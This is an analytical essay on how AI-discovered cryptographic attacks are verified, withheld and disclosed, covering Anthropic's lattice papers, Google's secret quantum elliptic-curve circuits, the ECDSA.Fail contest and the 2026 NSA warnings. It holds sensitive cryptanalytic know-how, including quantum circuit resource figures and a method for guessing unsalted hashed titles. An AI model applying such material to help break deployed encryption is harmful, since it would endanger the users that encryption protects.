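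Copies are harder to control. The model's written reasoning may contain the whole idea of the proof, and logs, backups and crash reports may hold parts of it. If the company trains a later model on those records, that model may learn the method. But if the company deletes everything, it can't repeat the check after someone finds a bug in the checker. Keeping one encrypted copy would let the company repeat the check, but that copy would be worth stealing.

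Christiano's encrypted box would prevent most stray copies, because the proof would never exist in readable form. But whoever held the decryption key could still read it, and computing on encrypted data is much slower than ordinary computing.

Finally, someone can ask the model for a sealed result again. If Anthropic had deleted the HAWK attack, anyone with the same model and roughly $100,000 might have been able to recreate it. To keep a result sealed, the operator has to control who can use the model, and for what purposes, for as long as the model exists.

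### The lattice papers

Even a perfect sealed checker can't determine whether a valid attack would be catastrophic or merely interesting. To find out, a company can show the result to a few experts it trusts, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

On 15 November, the night before about 20 leading cryptographers met for a workshop at MIT, an Anthropic employee posted a 283-page draft in the group's Slack channel. According to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic on AI*, the employee had declined an invitation to the workshop and sent the paper because the others might find it interesting. The employee asked them to share it only with close collaborators. The cryptographers stayed up analysing it and compared notes in the morning. Anthropic also gave drafts to the US government.

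The draft described an attack on structured lattices. Describing an ordinary lattice takes a large table of numbers. In a structured lattice, an algebraic rule generates the whole table from a short list. The rule keeps keys small, but an attacker may be able to exploit it. ML-KEM, the main post-quantum encryption standard, uses structured lattices, and its smallest public key is 800 bytes. The public key in the corresponding version of FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, is 9,616 bytes. ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, also uses structured lattices.

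Anthropic's algorithm needs a quantum computer and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the lattice's size but eventually much more slowly than the running time of an exponential attack. These growth rates don't determine which attack is faster at the sizes people use. Suppose, with invented formulas, that an old attack on a lattice of size n takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)^4). At n = 1,024, the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^10,000. The new attack is faster at n = 2^20, or about a million, where it takes 2^160,000 steps and the old one takes 2^262,144. Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it is faster only on problems too large to arise in practice, and the draft's title began with that word.

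The public knew none of this. On 26 November *Nature* asked whether AI had cracked internet encryption, noting that the breakthrough was only a rumour. By the weekend people online were claiming that a laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA, although the draft had nothing to do with RSA.

Meanwhile, people from the workshop had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to respond to the draft. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) lists Dan Boneh, Matthew Green and Vinod Vaikuntanathan among the group's 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The group advises on how to disclose a break, inform the people it affects and plan for resilience.

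Early on Sunday 29 November, Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the group's website, which promised a statement but did not yet have one. By midday the post had more than 1.9 million views. Weis explained that the group was independent of Anthropic and that the link was not an announcement. The same day, Elon Musk told his nearly 240 million followers that he had heard the RSA rumour "from a few people". The paper's title leaked soon afterwards.

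Anthropic published the main paper and three others on the evening of 30 November, 15 days after the draft reached the workshop. It also released a formal version of the main claims in Lean, as Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* notes. The review group published its assessment soon after.

### What the panel could judge

A proof checker could confirm the algorithm, but the panel had to work out what it meant for people who use encryption.

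| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does the algorithm solve the stated lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time? | Yes | Formal proof |
| Does it threaten ML-KEM or ML-DSA at the sizes in use? | No, it is far slower than known attacks | Cost estimates by Anthropic and the panel |
| Will the attack improve? | Probably soon, but perhaps never enough to threaten the standards | The panel's judgement |
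| Should organisations delay the move to post-quantum cryptography? | No, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources | Comparison of the two risks |

Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM researcher and member of the panel, gave a sense of the cost in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs against the weakest versions of the two standards. That is about 10^301 operations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. (NPR gave 2^1000 as the number of qubits, but Lyubashevsky was counting operations.)

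Someone could have stated the resources this attack needs as a theorem and had Lean check it. But they would first have had to know that this was the right theorem to check, and which other attacks to compare this one with. The theorem would also have covered only this version of the algorithm. The panel expects improvements, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, and considers the key question to be whether they could ever make it feasible to break the real standards. No existing proof answers that question, and nobody has a quantum computer suitable for testing it.

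The panel also weighed risks in forming its advice. It recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and building systems whose ciphers engineers can replace quickly. It asked NIST to standardise a wider variety of schemes, even if some were less efficient. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise left its advice on replacing older encryption unchanged.

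People who accepted the result still disagreed about what to do. Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in structured lattices but still considered ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key schemes available. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher, urged other cryptocurrencies to abandon lattice signatures for ones based on hash functions. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, asked for new foundations for systems that compute on encrypted data, the technique behind Christiano's box. The three other papers gave reason for more confidence in unstructured lattices, and Anthropic's overall confidence in them had risen.

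Outsiders can compare the panel's assessment with the published papers. If Anthropic had kept the papers secret, outsiders would have had to trust the panel without knowing much about how it worked. The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'* reported that the panel's website did not explain how it chose cases, how it would publish findings or whether it had any formal authority. The members were independent of Anthropic, but they could review the draft only because Anthropic had chosen to share it. A company could send a panel only its harmless results and withhold the dangerous ones.

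Each added expert is another person who might leak, but a panel may not need to see everything. The theorem and an estimate of the running time at real key sizes would have been enough to show that the lattice attack was impractical as it stood. But the members had to know how the algorithm worked to judge how much others might improve it.

### The alarm over a harmless result

Before the papers appeared, the rumours had led people to go without sleep for two days, draw up emergency plans and pay for consultants, according to Kostas Chalkias, co-founder of the blockchain company Mysten Labs. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". On the Monday, before publication, he had said publicly, on his own initiative, that the result did not appear to affect Bitcoin or Ethereum.

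The panel could have said something similar, but its members did not think it was their place. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell University told CNN that the paper "wasn't our news to share" and that Anthropic's publication date kept shifting. One member called putting up the website before the paper came out "kind of dumb". Knodel finds it ironic that people took the existence of a group formed to give measured advice as evidence of a catastrophe.

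In Anthropic's defence, the lattice papers may not have caused all of the alarm. James Lyne, who heads the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organisation, suspects that rumours about the papers had merged with rumours about the more serious findings that US agencies disclosed two days later. If so, the public was partly right to worry, but not about the lattice papers. In November, Anthropic could truthfully have said that its lattice result threatened nobody, but it probably could not have said the same of everything it had found.

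Still, the critics are right about the lattice paper. The harm came mainly from saying nothing about its subject, rather than from keeping the method private for 15 days. One sentence could have made clear that the draft concerned lattices rather than RSA and that the attack was impractical, without giving an attacker anything useful.

Chris Peikert, another member of the panel, had warned of this problem on 20 November. In Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*, Peikert argues that uncertainty about how AI performs against common ciphers could drive users away from sound ones. Peikert wants AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models, with enough computing time to test them. Reviewers could then investigate a cipher themselves and depend less on the drafts a company chose to send.

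Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* proposes that laboratories and reviewers issue a short, dated assessment whenever a credible and widely discussed result needs review. The assessment would state what they had established, who had checked it, what remained uncertain and whether anyone needed to act. If the details had to stay private, it would give a date for the next update. The article cites five experiments with 5,780 participants in which admitting uncertainty generally reduced trust only slightly.

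Such notices would have prevented much of the panic in November, but they would make dangerous results harder to conceal. If reviewers routinely cleared harmless results in public within a few days, people would notice when a result wasn't cleared. If a panel then refused to comment on a rumour about a particular cipher, attackers would know which cipher to examine.

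## How long a withheld method stays secret

Researchers who withhold an attack hope that users will replace the vulnerable cipher before anyone else works out the attack. Their critics doubt the secret will last that long. Google's withheld quantum circuits are the best recent test. Google had announced how many qubits and gates the circuits needed, so outsiders who built their own could tell when they had matched Google's numbers.

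### Google's circuits

Google announced its attack on elliptic-curve cryptography at the end of March 2026. Somebody published an equivalent attack 63 days later, according to the consultant Marin Ivezic (2026) in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*.

In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), the French researcher André Schrottenloher describes two circuits. Like Google's pair, one saves qubits and the other saves gates. Each needs about 1.5% more qubits than Google's equivalent and, by Schrottenloher's estimate, 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. The paper's own comparison gives about 11% for a single addition, but Google published only upper limits, so the true difference may be smaller. The circuits made no mistakes on 10,000 random inputs. Schrottenloher released the code, following the earlier custom of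 making such results fully reproducible, and treated Google's arguments for secrecy as outside the paper's scope.

Google's files are still secret, but somebody who wants to run the attack doesn't need them. Gidney, who had found the improvement behind the files, confirmed on 1 June that Schrottenloher's design used the same key ideas and differed only in its details.

*Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach. It develops a 2003 design into one that needs only 835 qubits, 29% fewer than Google's smaller circuit, though the whole attack would take about 24 times as many gates. An earlier version appeared in the first days of April, so the researchers must have started before Google's announcement.

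### How a contest passed Google's figures

ECDSA.Fail is a public contest named after ECDSA, a signature scheme that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. Entrants, many of them from cryptocurrency companies, competed to design the most efficient quantum circuit for adding two points on the currencies' elliptic curve, and they could use AI agents. A program tested each circuit on about 9,000 inputs generated from the circuit itself, as Google's checking program had done. Anyone could build on the accepted entries. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates, because needing more memory or more time makes an attack harder to run.

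Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that the starting circuit scored 10.75 billion. By 26 July, about eight weeks into the contest, more than 100 contributors had cut the score by 86%, to half of Google's best figure.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Product | Point to be added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 3.173 billion | Looked up in a table |
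| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 2.993 billion | Looked up in a table |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.39 million | about 2.85 billion | Looked up in a table |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.86 million | about 2.7 billion | Looked up in a table |
| ECDSA.Fail, best score by 26 July | 1,151 | 1,299,453 | 1.496 billion | Known in advance |
| ECDSA.Fail, adapted version | 1,162 | 1,684,161 | 1.957 billion | Looked up in a table |

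The products are not strictly comparable. In the real attack, the quantum computer looks up the point in a table and handles many possible points at once. The contest circuits add a point known in advance, which allows shortcuts. Long and colleagues therefore built the adapted version, which needs about 30% more gates than the winning circuit but still has a product about a third below Google's. Its figures include the lookup. According to Schrottenloher, the figures for the Google and Schrottenloher circuits omit the lookup and so slightly understate the resources required.

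Google's gate counts are upper limits, while the contest's are averages over the test inputs. Long and colleagues call their comparisons contextual and do not claim their circuits are formally superior.

The contest's test was also easier to pass than it looks, because entrants could make trivial changes to a circuit to get new sets of test inputs until it passed. Of the 400 accepted changes that Long and colleagues classified, 19 did little more than change the test inputs. The best circuit of 26 July was wrong on 0.192% of 100,000 fresh inputs. A circuit with that error rate would pass 9,024 random tests only about once in 34 million attempts. An attacker could probably tolerate the errors. If these errors carried over unchanged to the full attack, with its 28 additions, about one attempt in 20 would fail.

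Later circuits improved on these figures. One lowered the score to 1.259 billion, and another used only 813 qubits, though circuits this small need hundreds of times as many gates. In *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) also repaired one design to make it more reliable. The repaired version needs 1,419 qubits and 1.356 million gates. They found no failures on 100,000 fresh inputs, though they can still construct inputs that exceed its limits.

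AI agents did much of the implementation and testing, while people supplied most of the research ideas. In one late improvement, an entrant using agents combined two known techniques into a substantially different design. The contest had no comparison group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much the agents shortened the work.

Long and colleagues argue in their safety discussion that they improved one component and did not produce an attack that anyone can run. Their circuits leave out error correction, and nobody has assembled them into a complete, tested attack. They say they published openly to support reproducible research, help people assess the risk and encourage a timely move to post-quantum cryptography.

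The point about components is correct but does not settle whether to publish, because Google's secret circuits were the same component. Either the component is too incomplete to be dangerous and Google had little reason to hide it, or Google was right to worry and the contest gave future attackers something better than what Google was hiding. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both Google's paper and the contest paper, and Gidney and a Google colleague reviewed drafts of the contest paper.

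### Why the secret did not last

Gidney's team had not expected its method to stay secret until the end of the year, mainly because it had already published a multiplication technique in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. That paper appeared in October 2025, according to Ivezic, and Schrottenloher credits it with the main idea of the new circuits. Google's announcement also described the overall structure of the attack, which was standard, so Schrottenloher knew which part to improve.

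This is the best supported of Gidney's explanations, and it limits what we can conclude from the case. The 63 days are how long a specialist took to combine ideas already in print. If the main idea had never been published, the secret might have lasted much longer.

Gidney also blames the attention that secrecy attracts. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks a widely publicised puzzle could easily multiply the number of people working on it by a hundred. He says a point-addition challenge, evidently ECDSA.Fail, was a direct consequence of Google's paper. But the first person to match Google was a specialist who had already published on this kind of attack, and Luo and colleagues had started before the announcement. The extra attention therefore better explains how outsiders overtook Google than how they caught up.

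Knowing that a solution exists can also help people find it. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who as a student in 1939 copied two unsolved statistics problems from a blackboard, mistook them for homework and solved them. But the story is remembered partly because it is unusual, and students' failed attempts at such problems are rarely recorded.

The contest is a better test, and its evidence is mixed. Entrants knew from the start, from Google's figures, that a circuit with 1,175 qubits was possible. They got from 2,715 qubits to about 2,002 by refining the contest's original design, but reached 1,168 only after switching to the design that Schrottenloher had adapted from the Google team's earlier paper. Most of the progress towards the smallest circuits also came from published work, including that of Luo and colleagues. Schrottenloher's paper came out at about the time the contest opened,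 so nobody can say whether the entrants would eventually have got that far without it.

Gidney's last objection is that criminals or spies could threaten whoever announces a secret attack. No public report describes threats against Google's team, but that doesn't test the objection, because Gidney applies it mainly to a world where quantum computers can run the circuits. Provers could protect themselves by staying anonymous, but people would then have less reason to believe them.

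Gidney takes this as a reason to publish openly, but his evidence is strongest against announcing a result while hiding the method, since the announcement attracts competitors and gives them a target. The same evidence could support saying nothing at all, which would attract no rivals but would leave users unaware that the attack had become easier.

### Slower and faster cases

Some secrets have lasted much longer. Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher by studying how differences between two messages affect their encrypted versions. IBM's designers knew of it by 1974, while developing DES, which became the US government's standard cipher in 1977. They chose the cipher's internal tables to resist the technique and, after talking to the NSA, kept their reasons secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990, about 16 years after IBM's designers knew of it.

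The tables were public throughout. Outsiders could see that the designers had not picked them at random, and some suspected a hidden weakness. Biham and Shamir instead found that DES resisted their attack unusually well, and that small changes to the tables made it much weaker. The public tables carried a trace of the secret technique, but for years nobody outside could interpret it. Mathematicians explained the Jacobian counterexample within a day, so the time needed to work out a method from a visible trace can vary widely.

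The long secrecy harmed designers who did not know what to defend against. In 1987 researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published a fast cipher called FEAL, and Biham and Shamir later used differential cryptanalysis to break versions of it. FEAL's designers might have avoided the weakness if they had known IBM's design principles.

Unlike Google, IBM and the NSA announced nothing and worked in a field that few people outside governments studied in the 1970s, which made their secret easier to keep. But even unannounced methods were sometimes rediscovered within a few years. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised essentially the same encryption system that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found independently in 1977. GCHQ acknowledged Cocks's work only in 1997.

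One likely reason for the difference is that outsiders working on public-key encryption had a clear question to answer. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976 and asked how to build a practical system, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman were trying to answer that question. Nobody had publicly posed a comparable question that would have led researchers to differential cryptanalysis.

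ROCA is a flaw in RSA keys generated by widely used security chips. Researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic reported it privately to the chips' maker, Infineon, in February 2017. Nobody is known to have rediscovered it in the eight months before the public announcement on 16 October. The researchers then explained which products were at risk and how much an attack would cost, and released a tool that recognised weak keys. They withheld the attack itself until a conference about two weeks later.

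Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange reconstructed the attack from this limited disclosure, and on 5 November they published an account of how they had done it. The tool was a valuable clue because it had to contain the pattern that distinguished weak keys from sound ones. The name ROCA was another clue, because it stands for "Return of Coppersmith's Attack" and so refers to Don Coppersmith's 1996 technique for completing a partly known prime.

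| Withheld method | What outsiders had to work with | Time until outsiders published an equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | The tables of DES, without an explanation | About 16 years |
| GCHQ's version of RSA | A public question, but no hint that GCHQ had an answer | About 4 years |
| Google's circuits | The resources needed, the overall structure and an earlier paper with the main idea | 63 days |
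| ROCA, after its announcement | The affected products, the likely cost, a detection tool and the attack's name | Less than 3 weeks |

In these four cases, the method stayed secret for less time when outsiders had more information. The ROCA researchers could hardly have avoided giving some away, because users needed the tool to find out whether their keys were weak. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and they also differ in difficulty and in how many people were working in the field at the time.

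Whether a delay is useful depends on how long repairs take. In 2008 Sotirov and colleagues held back details of their MD5 attack for about ten weeks, and the affected certification authorities stopped using MD5 within hours. Even a secret as short-lived as ROCA's would have given them enough time. Estonia, whose national identity cards used the chips affected by ROCA, needed longer. Its authorities learned of the flaw at the end of August 2017 and suspended the electronic functions of about 760,000 cards on 3 November, so most of their time to respond came before the public announcement.

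The secrecy lasted 63 days, less than 4% of the time between Google's announcement and the official 2031 target for elliptic curves. Nobody had a quantum computer that could use the circuits during that time, so the secrecy prevented no attacks. It would have been useful only if it had lasted until such a computer existed.

### A title guessed from its hash

A badly made commitment can also reveal a secret. In November 2026, the security researcher Michael Debono worked out the title of Anthropic's main lattice paper from its hash before Anthropic published the paper. The person who posted the hash had wanted to be able to prove later that they knew the title.

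Sources disagree about who posted the hash. The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) credits Nadim Kobeissi, and Freedom Bunker's *Bitcoin Hit $58K On “AI Broke Encryption” Panic* (2026) adds that Debono found a match within an hour. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, names Charles Hoskinson and links to Hoskinson's post.

The link makes Aaronson's account the more reliable one. The social network X encodes the time in each post's number, and Hoskinson's post came about ten hours before Debono's. Hoskinson therefore posted the hash first, on the evening of 29 November in the United States. Kobeissi may also have posted one the next morning. Applying the same hash function to the same title always gives the same result, so Debono's single answer could have matched both.

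Debono had the AI models Gemini and Fable help him guess titles, and checked whether any guess produced the posted hash. This did not require reversing the hash function, which nobody knows how to do. A guess has to be exact, because changing one capital letter changes the whole hash, but checking it takes almost no time. The Block repeated the calculation and confirmed the match.

The hash function used, SHA3-256, has 2^256 possible outputs, but this offers no protection when there are few plausible inputs. Suppose a title has ten places where the author could have chosen among 20 likely words. That allows 20^10 titles, or about ten trillion. A computer that checks a billion a second would try them all in less than three hours. Academic titles are also predictable, and an AI model trained on the field's papers can try the most likely ones first.

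The poster can prevent this by adding a long random string, called a salt, to the title before hashing it, and keeping the salt secret until the title is revealed. With 128 random bits, even someone who guessed the title correctly would have to try up to 2^128 salts to confirm it. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. The salt doesn't make cheating easier, since a dishonest poster would still have to find a different title and salt with the same hash.

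Google's hashes of its circuits are much safer than a hash of a title, even without a salt. A title is short and follows conventions, which makes it easier to guess. A circuit file may list millions of operations, and changing any one of them changes the hash, so there are far too many possible files to guess. Schrottenloher found the same key ideas and still ended up with a different circuit.

The guessed title revealed the subject of the paper and the kind of speed it claimed, but not the method. Aaronson could explain that day why the result mattered, but wrote that people would have to wait for the paper to learn how the algorithm worked. By then a workshop-sized group of cryptographers had had the draft for two weeks. The result's existence had become known, but no public report describes a leak of the method.

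### The secrets nobody hears about

These examples are subject to selection bias because they include only secrets that eventually came out. A method that an intelligence agency found in 1985 and still keeps secret would not be among them.

Studying only the methods that have become public can make secrecy look less durable than it is, because it leaves out those that are still secret. Suppose ten organisations each hid a method in 2000, and four of the methods have since become public, after an average of five years. Anyone who studied only those four would conclude that secrets last about five years. The other six would already have stayed secret for 26 years, and nobody could say when they would become public.

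These examples can also make secrecy look more durable than it is. We know the date of Schrottenloher's reconstruction because Schrottenloher published it, but a criminal or spy who rebuilt Google's circuits in April would have told nobody. Google's method therefore stayed secret for at most 63 days after the announcement. Similarly, foreign agencies may have discovered differential cryptanalysis before the 16 years were up. The date of the first public reconstruction can badly mislead users who need protection from such agencies.

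Groups with similar tools may also often make similar discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic independently found weaknesses in existing cryptography within a few months of each other, though they have not said whether the weaknesses were the same. A laboratory that keeps its result secret can't stop another from finding it.

Anyone planning to withhold a method could get better evidence of how long it would stay secret by asking a separate team to rebuild it. The team would have strong AI models, but would see only the planned announcement and the existing literature. If they quickly rebuilt the method, the secret would be unlikely to last. Failure would be less informative, because the real competitors might have more time, money or skill. The test would also tell more people that a secret existed, so the organisers would have to choose the team carefully.

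## Whether defenders can act on a result they have not seen

Withholding an attack gives defenders time to protect themselves, but that time is useful only if they can do so without seeing the attack. Publishing the details mainly helps attackers if defenders can build a fix without them, but when the fix depends on those details, secrecy mainly helps anyone else who has found the same flaw.

### Who gains from publication

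*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to compare what attackers and defenders gain. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI and its critics both borrowed arguments from software security, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these arguments applied directly to AI research.

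How much attackers gain from publication depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing of it from each other, and on whether they could use it. Publication most helps people who can apply a result but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose an attack on a cipher needs a supercomputer. Ordinary criminals couldn't run it, and the largest intelligence agencies might already have it, so the main beneficiary might be a smaller state with plenty of computing power but few cryptographers.

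Defenders gain little if they already know about the problem or if no good solution exists. When there is a solution, their gain depends largely on how easily it spreads, and a fix that millions of people have to install themselves may take years.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the popular argument for publishing that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. Every researcher could say this, so they want each one to ask what rule the whole field should follow. On this view, Schrottenloher's reconstruction of Google's circuits doesn't by itself show that Google should have published them. But Shevlane and Dafoe do consider the chance that attackers will find a result themselves, which is the danger OpenAI and Anthropic mention when they argue against slowing research.

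The framework covers only security, not the other benefits of open science. It also assigns no weights to its factors, so two people can agree on every factor and still reach opposite conclusions.

### A bug, a cipher and a chip

Shevlane and Dafoe think that publishing details of software flaws is often good for security, at least after the developer has had time to prepare a patch. A patch usually takes weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches many users automatically. But the developer can't write it without knowing what the flaw is.

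Their contrasting example is a lock that a master key can open. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze showed how someone with an ordinary key to one door in a building could make the master key that opens all of them. Blaze acknowledged that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Owners would have had to change locks by hand all over the world, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge is a more extreme case, because it doesn't help anyone protect themselves against a nuclear weapon.

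Shevlane and Dafoe do not work through the case of a broken cipher. The last two columns of this table apply their questions to ciphers and hardware, and the answers in those columns are inferences from their framework, not their own.

| | Software bug with a patch | Cipher with a ready replacement | Standard built into hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find the flaw themselves? | Often | Perhaps a few, and more as AI improves | Perhaps a few, and more as AI improves |
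| Does anyone need the details to make a fix? | Yes, the developer | No, the replacement exists | No, but it needs new devices |
| How does the fix spread? | Often by automatic update | By changing software at both ends of a connection | By replacing equipment |
| What can users do after a bare warning? | Little until the patch arrives | Switch | Stop buying vulnerable devices and isolate old ones |

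The usual case for disclosing an attack is much weaker when the cipher has a replacement. NIST finished its first post-quantum standards in 2024 because quantum computers would eventually break the older systems. Users can switch to those standards without knowing how an attack on the older systems works, but an attacker can't do much without the method.

Hardware is harder to protect, whether or not defenders have seen the details. Many devices contain a root of trust, a small component that uses a public key to check the manufacturer's signature on new software. Anyone who breaks the signature scheme can forge software that the device will accept. The manufacturer may be unable to replace the key, because it is built into the chip. The NSA warns that such components may be impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National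 Security Systems*. An early warning still helps people who are about to buy equipment, since any vulnerable device they install may stay in use for decades.

### The warnings of 2 December

The first week of December 2026 tested whether defenders could act on a warning without seeing the result behind it. On 2 December the NSA told operators of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies' discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, posed a "significant threat". The same day, in a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the cybersecurity agency CISA, it said that the recent advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported both statements.

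Readers found this hard to interpret, and a Reuters story published by CNA, *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, called the NSA's warning enigmatic. The statements are compatible, however, because a threat can be immediate for a few important targets without being widespread. Firefox's cryptographers adopted this reading in Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*. They assumed that wealthy states might now be able to break at least one widely used public-key system, which would be an "immediate but narrow threat".

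The agencies did not name the system. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that their joint statement also gave banks and other companies no specific deadlines or technical requirements. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, cites a US official who said only that the warning concerned a different discovery from those in Anthropic's lattice papers.

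Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the next day without changing its timetable. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, urged organisations with valuable data or critical systems to finish their most important replacements by 1 January 2031, but advised "a measured approach" for most users. Under the full timetable, which ITPro sets out, organisations should have a plan by 2028 and replace everything by 2035. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC official who had confirmed the discovery was valid, told reporters that people must now meet the deadlines because of it, according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems as AI fears mount*.

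Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also issued a joint statement "strongly" supporting the US guidance. They didn't say which systems were weak.

American agencies already had to make most of these changes. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a June order required them to move high-value systems to post-quantum cryptography for certain uses by 2030 or 2031. Operators didn't need to know about the attack to follow the NSA's new list of actions either. The NSA asked them to find where they used vulnerable cryptography, write the new standards into purchase contracts, plan to replace hardware, and isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix at once. The warning was thus a reason to do planned work sooner, and an organisation that followed it would have wasted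 little even if the discovery had turned out to be minor.

### What the browser makers changed

A browser and a secure website use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key for encrypting their traffic, and the site also uses it to prove its identity with a web certificate. Defenders had a replacement ready for key agreement but not for certificates.

For encryption, browsers and servers can use a hybrid that combines an older elliptic-curve method, X25519, with the post-quantum standard ML-KEM. An eavesdropper has to break both to read the traffic, so a site owner who turns the hybrid on doesn't need to know whether X25519 is still safe. Firefox has supported the hybrid since October 2024, and Mozilla reports that 52% of the secure connections Firefox starts have post-quantum protection. Whitehouse put the share of British internet traffic with such protection at about 70%. Many of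 the remaining servers just haven't turned the hybrid on.

No publicly trusted certification authority yet issues post-quantum web certificates. Google expects a new design, Merkle Tree Certificates, to be available very early in 2027. Until then, a defender who distrusts one older system can only switch to a stronger older one.

In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, Google announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certification authorities' keys that use P-256, a common elliptic curve. Chrome will then show a full-page warning to anyone who visits a site whose certificate depends on such a key. Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026) advises site owners to check the keys of every authority in their certificate chain, since an intermediate authority may use P-256 even if the one above it doesn't.

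The change affects many sites. Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026) cites a count in which 64 issuers with P-256 keys had signed 173.2 million of November's 629.3 million new web certificates, or 27.5%. Google, OpenAI, the FBI and Anthropic's service for developers were using certificates that depended on such keys. CNA reports that a larger share, a little over half, of certificates contain a P-256 key. That figure counts the sites' own keys, which Google wants owners to replace but doesn't yet require them to.

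A defender who knows nothing about the attack can still rank keys by the damage a forgery would do, and it makes sense to deal with the certificate authorities first. Someone who breaks an authority's key can forge certificates for other sites, while breaking a single site's key only lets them impersonate that site. Avesta Hojjati of the security firm Netwrix pointed out that one authority's key can affect millions of sites.

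| Organisation | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Google Trust Services, Google's certification authority | RSA certificate chains as the default | Already made; hopes to stop issuing the discouraged chains by about 11 December 2026 |
| Chrome | No trust in authorities' P-256 keys | 15 March 2027 |
| Cloudflare | Post-quantum protection for most critical systems | End of March 2027 |
| Mozilla | P-384, a larger curve, ahead of P-256 and X25519 when the hybrid is unavailable | None given |
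| Mozilla | Talks with authorities that still use weaker keys | None given |

Chrome's deadline came 103 days after the NSA's warning, not much longer than the 90 days Project Zero normally allows for fixing a software flaw. Replacing a cipher usually takes years, but here Google could set a date that a few dozen issuers had to meet to keep their customers. Shevlane and Dafoe's point about central control explains much of the difference. Nobody has similar control over the chips in medical devices or power stations.

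Google's actions are weak evidence that defenders can act without the details, because the government briefed Google and other companies and may have given it some. Mozilla is a better test. It wrote that nobody had told it the nature of the discoveries, yet it chose interim measures within about two days. But Mozilla had more to go on than the official statements. It "understood" that the advance involved ordinary computers, which neither US statement had said, and it did not explain how it knew. It could also draw on experts' guesses and Google's behaviour.

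### Clues for both sides

Attackers could read the same clues. The companies had withheld the names of the weak ciphers, but any briefed company that hurried to replace one hinted at which it was. CNA reports that several cryptographers had already guessed P-256, partly because the NSA dropped it from its recommendations in 2015. Google's decision made that guess more credible, but it is still an inference, since neither Google nor the laboratories have confirmed that P-256 is weak. Nadim Kobeissi, the cryptographer who had received a draft of Anthropic's lattice paper, said that nothing in the browser makers' announcements suggested they believed in a practical break today.

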